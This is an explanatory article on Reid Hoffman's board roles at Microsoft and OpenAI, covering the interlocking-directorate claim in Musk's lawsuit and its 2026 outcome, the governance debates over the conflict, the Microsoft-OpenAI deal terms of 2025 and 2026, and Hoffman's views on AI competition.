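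On 10 January 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disputed that defence, telling the court that resigning does not by itself end a Section 8 claim. In *TRW v. FTC*, an appeals court had let a case continue even though a director had resigned, decided not to stand again and sworn to avoid such positions in future. The agencies said a claim might survive because the defendants might break the same law again, or because a company might still hold sensitive information obtained through the shared director. They took no position on whether Hoffman or anyone else had broken the law.

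In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak, objected to an argument about the FTC's power to stop unfair competition, which the agencies had used to help interpret a California law. He said a ruling on the state law could not affect the FTC's powers. He supported filing the rest, including the part about Section 8. He also welcomed the FTC's defence of Musk's interests after what he called its "multi-year war" against Musk.

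Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim on 4 March 2025 for lack of standing. Standing depends on whether the plaintiff had a live injury to complain about when the claim began, while the related doctrine of mootness concerns whether a valid lawsuit can continue after the defendant stops the disputed conduct. She held that later Supreme Court decisions prevented her from using the rule in *TRW* to create standing where there had been none.

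Hoffman had left about a year and a half before Musk asked for an injunction, and Templeton about four months before. Musk's side argued that the overlap might resume, citing Hoffman's unhappiness about resigning, but the judge said this was not evidence of a real threat. She denied the injunction and dismissed the claim without deciding whether Microsoft and OpenAI had been competitors.

Musk's lawyers nevertheless included the claim again in the complaint they filed on 22 May 2025. They asked for triple damages as well as an injunction, and may have thought the claim could survive because a plaintiff can seek damages for past harm without showing that the harm will recur. By then, the claim was unlikely to be heard soon. *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed* (Miller, 2025) had reported in April that the judge would put the antitrust claims on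 hold while the claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose went ahead.

Musk lost on those claims. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

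The court may still hear Musk's antitrust claims. Swift (2026) reported after the verdict that both sides were turning to a possible second phase of the trial, though the judge had remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Such competition would weaken an argument that OpenAI and Microsoft have a monopoly, but it matters less under Section 8, where the issue is whether the two companies compete with each other. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that Musk won an order in July that could lead to the court considering his antitrust claims. It is unclear whether the claim about Hoffman would be among them.

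### Should he have resigned from Microsoft's board?

Some governance specialists thought Hoffman's roles conflicted even before the Inflection deal. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," Charles Elson of the University of Delaware told Meyer in December 2023. Nell Minow, vice chair of the governance consultancy ValueEdge Advisors, said directors like Hoffman should choose one company and give up the other seat. She doubted recusal could work, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy".

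David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies there often invite such people onto their boards for their knowledge of the industry. The companies have to judge whether that knowledge is worth the risk, and whether they trust these people not to misuse what they learn as directors.

Albergotti made a similar case for keeping Hoffman at OpenAI. He argued that a start-up can be better off with an experienced director who appears conflicted than with an inexperienced one who does not. Hoffman had been through management disputes before and might have stopped the attempt to remove Altman. He also had little reason to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI, because he was so rich and well established that Inflection's failure would hardly have hurt him.

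That answers the suspicion that Hoffman would act in bad faith, but even an honest director who knows one company's plans cannot forget them when advising its competitor. Recusal could have worked reasonably well for a single transaction such as the Inflection deal. It was poorly suited to the months when Inflection and Microsoft were both trying to build the same kind of assistant, and Minow and Elson have the better argument about that period.

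Microsoft's shareholders showed little interest in whether Hoffman's roles conflicted. Three of the six shareholder proposals on the ballot in December 2024 were about AI, covering oil and gas, misinformation and the sources of training data, but none concerned directors' interests in AI companies. The National Legal and Policy Center's three campaigns against Hoffman also attracted little support. Chia told Meyer in 2023 that shareholders very rarely vote a director out, and that this form of accountability "usually does not hold anybody accountable".

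## How has Hoffman defended the partnership, and how does he see Microsoft's place in frontier AI?

Hoffman defends the partnership mainly by arguing that OpenAI needed more money and computing power than donors would give, and that Microsoft supplied both without taking control. The record supports him on the funding but only partly on control, because Microsoft had approval rights over major changes at OpenAI. He has said less about Microsoft's place in frontier AI.

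Hoffman has a financial interest in the companies he was judging. Microsoft pays its outside directors partly in shares, Hoffman's charitable foundation owns shares in OpenAI, and he has invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Why OpenAI needed a large company

When Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, he mostly discussed his own position. Gulf News, in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*, quoted him as wanting to think "beyond any one application, company, industry". Malay Mail (2023) reported that he believed OpenAI had avoided conflicts up to then.

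Hoffman defended the partnership at length in mid-2024 on a podcast hosted by Eric Ries. The transcript appears in the Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Curated conversations*. Ries founded the exchange and Hoffman had invested in it, so this was a friendly interview.

Hoffman told Ries that he gave the nonprofit about $10 million early on and more for salaries after Musk left. Altman then tried to raise money from philanthropists for computing. Hoffman said donors might give a technology project a couple of million dollars, but that raising hundreds of millions or billions from them was "actually extremely difficult". Altman next proposed an investment partnership and asked Hoffman to help lead it. After that, OpenAI needed another billion dollars and a great deal of infrastructure, and there were "only a couple companies they could really talk to".

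In January 2025, while promoting his book *Superagency*, Hoffman again told an interviewer that OpenAI had needed "massive capital" that philanthropy could not provide (Goldman, 2025, *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*). He also drew on his experience at Inflection, whose founders had concluded that a start-up in their field could not keep training such large models. The people who wanted to continue went to Microsoft.

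The sums support his argument. Investors other than Microsoft had put roughly $176 million into OpenAI's for-profit company by the time Microsoft added its $1 billion. In May 2020, about ten months after that deal, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI. The same month, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which it had trained on a cluster that Microsoft provided. This shows that OpenAI needed a very large backer, but not that the backer had to be Microsoft or that OpenAI had to give it exclusive rights. OpenAI had already bought computing from Amazon and Google.

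When Altman asked Hoffman which company to approach first, Hoffman recommended Microsoft because he knew Nadella "very well" and thought the two organisations' missions were compatible. He stressed to Ries that this was a suggestion, not an instruction, but he had a duty to serve Microsoft's shareholders when he made it.

When Ries asked whether he had introduced Altman to Nadella, Hoffman said yes. He may have meant their first meeting about an investment, but not their first contact, because the two men had been dealing with each other over Azure since 2016. He said his method was to brief each man separately on the other, suggest questions and shared interests, and then usually stay out of the room so that they would not talk through him. This adds some detail to the "conversations of trust" he mentioned in 2026.

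He also told Ries that both boards approved the first deal unanimously, except for his own abstention. If that is right, he sat out both votes but did not withdraw entirely from the discussions, because he said that people could ask him questions and he would tell them what he thought.

### Did Microsoft capture OpenAI?

In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Hoffman, by contrast, told Ries that the 2019 deal looked strange commercially because Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in a nonprofit's subsidiary in return for "a contract, but no real governance". He credited Altman and OpenAI with the structure, and Nadella and Scott with the courage to accept it.

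He praised Nadella's boldness again in June 2024 on the venture capital podcast 20VC. According to a transcript titled *Reid Hoffman* (2024), he said most chief executives of public companies would never have put a billion dollars into "a 501(c)(3)", a tax-exempt charity. The money actually went into OpenAI's capped-profit company.

The phrase "no real governance" also leaves out Microsoft's right to approve an OpenAI merger or change of structure, which a Microsoft executive testified about in Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft's side replies that the company had no board seat and never refused a request. That matters, but it does not settle how much influence the approval rights gave Microsoft, because OpenAI may have avoided making requests it expected Microsoft to reject.

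The best evidence against capture is that OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 without consulting their largest investor. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella then signalled a bigger role for Microsoft in OpenAI's governance, though he left it unclear whether he wanted seats on the board. Altman was back within days, after Microsoft had offered to hire him and his colleagues. Microsoft did not control OpenAI's directors, but it could make it very hard for them to stand by a decision it disliked.

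According to an automated summary of the 20VC interview *Reid Hoffman on Foundation Models* (2024), Hoffman blamed the crisis on the composition of OpenAI's board. He reportedly said that Altman had deliberately built an independent board, and that it had too much expertise in AI safety and too little in running a fast-growing company. He may be right about the experience it lacked, but the board's independence also allowed him to say that Microsoft had no real governance over OpenAI.

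Hoffman relied heavily on character to argue that Microsoft was a responsible partner. He told Ries that Nadella and Altman were both "humanists as technology leaders" who cared about what their products meant for people. Hoffman was judging two friends, and he sat on Microsoft's board at the time.

Elsewhere in the same interview, Hoffman set a more demanding standard. He said good governance "always comes from groups", such as juries, panels of scientists and auditors, and that a company should not simply ask people to trust it. By that standard, Nadella's good intentions are not enough. Somebody outside the two companies would have to be able to check what they were doing, and Hoffman did not say who that was.

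In response to worries that big technology companies will dominate AI, Hoffman said on 20VC that governments should care more about getting a good medical assistant and a tutor onto every citizen's phone. This is a reasonable argument for letting large companies build quickly, but it does not address whether one of them should be able to block changes at a nonprofit's subsidiary.

### Did the nonprofit mission survive?

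Hoffman told Goldman that OpenAI's changes of structure were "micro pivots", and that each kept its governance centred on benefiting humanity while bringing in the capital it needed. The latest, still under way in January 2025, was a conversion to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

However, Hoffman understood that the plan would give the nonprofit a large shareholding and make the company more independent of it. That would have weakened the nonprofit's power to enforce the mission, whatever the company's intentions. He also said that with hindsight "we would have started OpenAI as for-profit", which suggests he thought a company could pursue the mission without a charity in charge.

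OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. Under the structure it completed in October, the nonprofit holds a minority of the shares but appoints the company's directors. On paper, this gives the mission more protection than Hoffman expected it to need.

Hoffman dismissed Musk's complaint. He told Goldman that Musk was "grumpy" because he wanted shares, whereas a donor to a charity gets a tax deduction. This fits the evidence that Musk had sought control of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. But whether OpenAI broke its promises to donors doesn't depend on Musk's motives, and the 2026 verdict didn't decide that question because it was based on a filing deadline. Hoffman also had less reason than most donors to worry about the change, since his foundation had become an investor. A spokesperson told Goldman that any gains would go to his philanthropic work.

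### The 2025 and 2026 terms

The October 2025 reorganisation gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, which also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still reported the $250 billion figure a year later.

Some of Microsoft's rights under the agreement would have ended if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The companies had therefore agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

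They renegotiated in spring 2026. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, set out the main changes:

| | October 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with rights to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Some products for developers only on Azure | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |
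| Revenue sharing | Each company paid the other | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |
| AGI | Some terms depended on it | Clause removed |

The new terms weaken the charge that Microsoft captured OpenAI, at least for now, because a company that controlled OpenAI would have had little reason to give up exclusive rights. They also qualify Hoffman's argument about computing power, because Microsoft had enough for OpenAI in 2019 but OpenAI's needs kept growing. Sources told The Decoder that OpenAI was particularly worried about how quickly Musk's xAI was building a supercomputer. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a data-centre project with partners including Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Hoffman called it "an amazing project for America" and told Goldman that the money going into it reflected investors' interest in OpenAI.

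Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). That was about 11% of its total revenue, and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. It received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026), so the latest quarter was about two-thirds above that year's quarterly average.

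These figures include OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments as well as its Azure spending. Even if they were all Azure spending, OpenAI would need more than six years at the latest rate to spend $250 billion.

This leaves Microsoft exposed to OpenAI's fortunes. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) covers an August 2026 analysis of Microsoft's filings that put OpenAI's share of the company's AI revenue at about 70%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, according to Prior.

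### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has also been trying to depend less on OpenAI's technology. Suleyman, who came from Inflection in 2024, leads the group that builds its MAI models. In August 2025, Microsoft released an early version of MAI-1, a language model trained from scratch on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It has since added other MAI models.

In June 2026 an interviewer for Latent Space, a technology podcast, congratulated Nadella on building "a frontier neo lab inside of Microsoft in two years", though this praise did not measure the lab's capabilities. The same month, Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* discussed whether Microsoft could operate independently of the leading models. Microsoft's products suggest that it cannot yet do so comfortably. Malik noted that Microsoft had added Anthropic's Claude to parts of Copilot,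 which spreads its dependence over two suppliers but does not end it.

Hoffman recorded a conversation with Nadella that month for his podcast, *Possible*, but most of the case for Microsoft's strategy came from Nadella. According to an automated summary, *Satya Nadella: AI Is the Future of the Firm*, Nadella argued that businesses should build their own AI capabilities instead of just supplying data to the companies that make the largest models. He also advised them to use advanced models only for problems that require them. This approach would suit Microsoft, which can sell the tools and computing whichever model a customer chooses. Hoffman may agree, but the summary does not attribute the argument to him. Its attributions are not fully reliable, however, since it calls him "Reed Hastings".

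### Hoffman on the competition

In 2024 Hoffman expected the technology giants to do well. He mentioned Microsoft and Google to Ries as examples of "the frontier companies themselves". According to the 20VC summary, he gave new companies almost no chance of building frontier models by existing methods, though he thought a different approach might give them a chance. He advised start-ups to build on the giants' models or enter markets that the giants ignored. He predicted that the number of very large technology companies would grow from seven to about 15, and did not expect a monopoly.

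By June 2026, Hoffman was talking mainly about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public. He told el Kaliouby, in an interview published by Masters of Scale, that there was "a lot of room for both of them to win", though people like to tell such stories as "cage matches". He thought Anthropic was strongest in coding and was expanding into design and law, while ChatGPT was becoming the equivalent of Google search. He also thought OpenAI's coding product, Codex, deserved more attention. If AI became as widespread as electricity, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic would be two of its major providers.

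He was much harsher about xAI, which had sued him in 2024, calling it "a complete train wreck" at building models. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* that Hoffman had a vested interest in each of these positions. His view of OpenAI and Anthropic is still plausible, and Microsoft's decision to offer both companies' models in Copilot is some evidence for it.

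Hoffman did not mention Microsoft's own models in that interview. The closest he came was saying that buying GitHub had given Microsoft a part in the "coding revolution". He was still a director, so he may have felt unable to say more. According to the 20VC summary, he is open about which Microsoft matters he cannot discuss.

His opinion of Anthropic's prospects seems to have risen considerably. In 2024, according to the same summary, he expected cloud providers to absorb OpenAI's competitors and thought only OpenAI was too big to buy. Two years later, as an investor in both companies, he explained to el Kaliouby why each might be worth around a trillion dollars.
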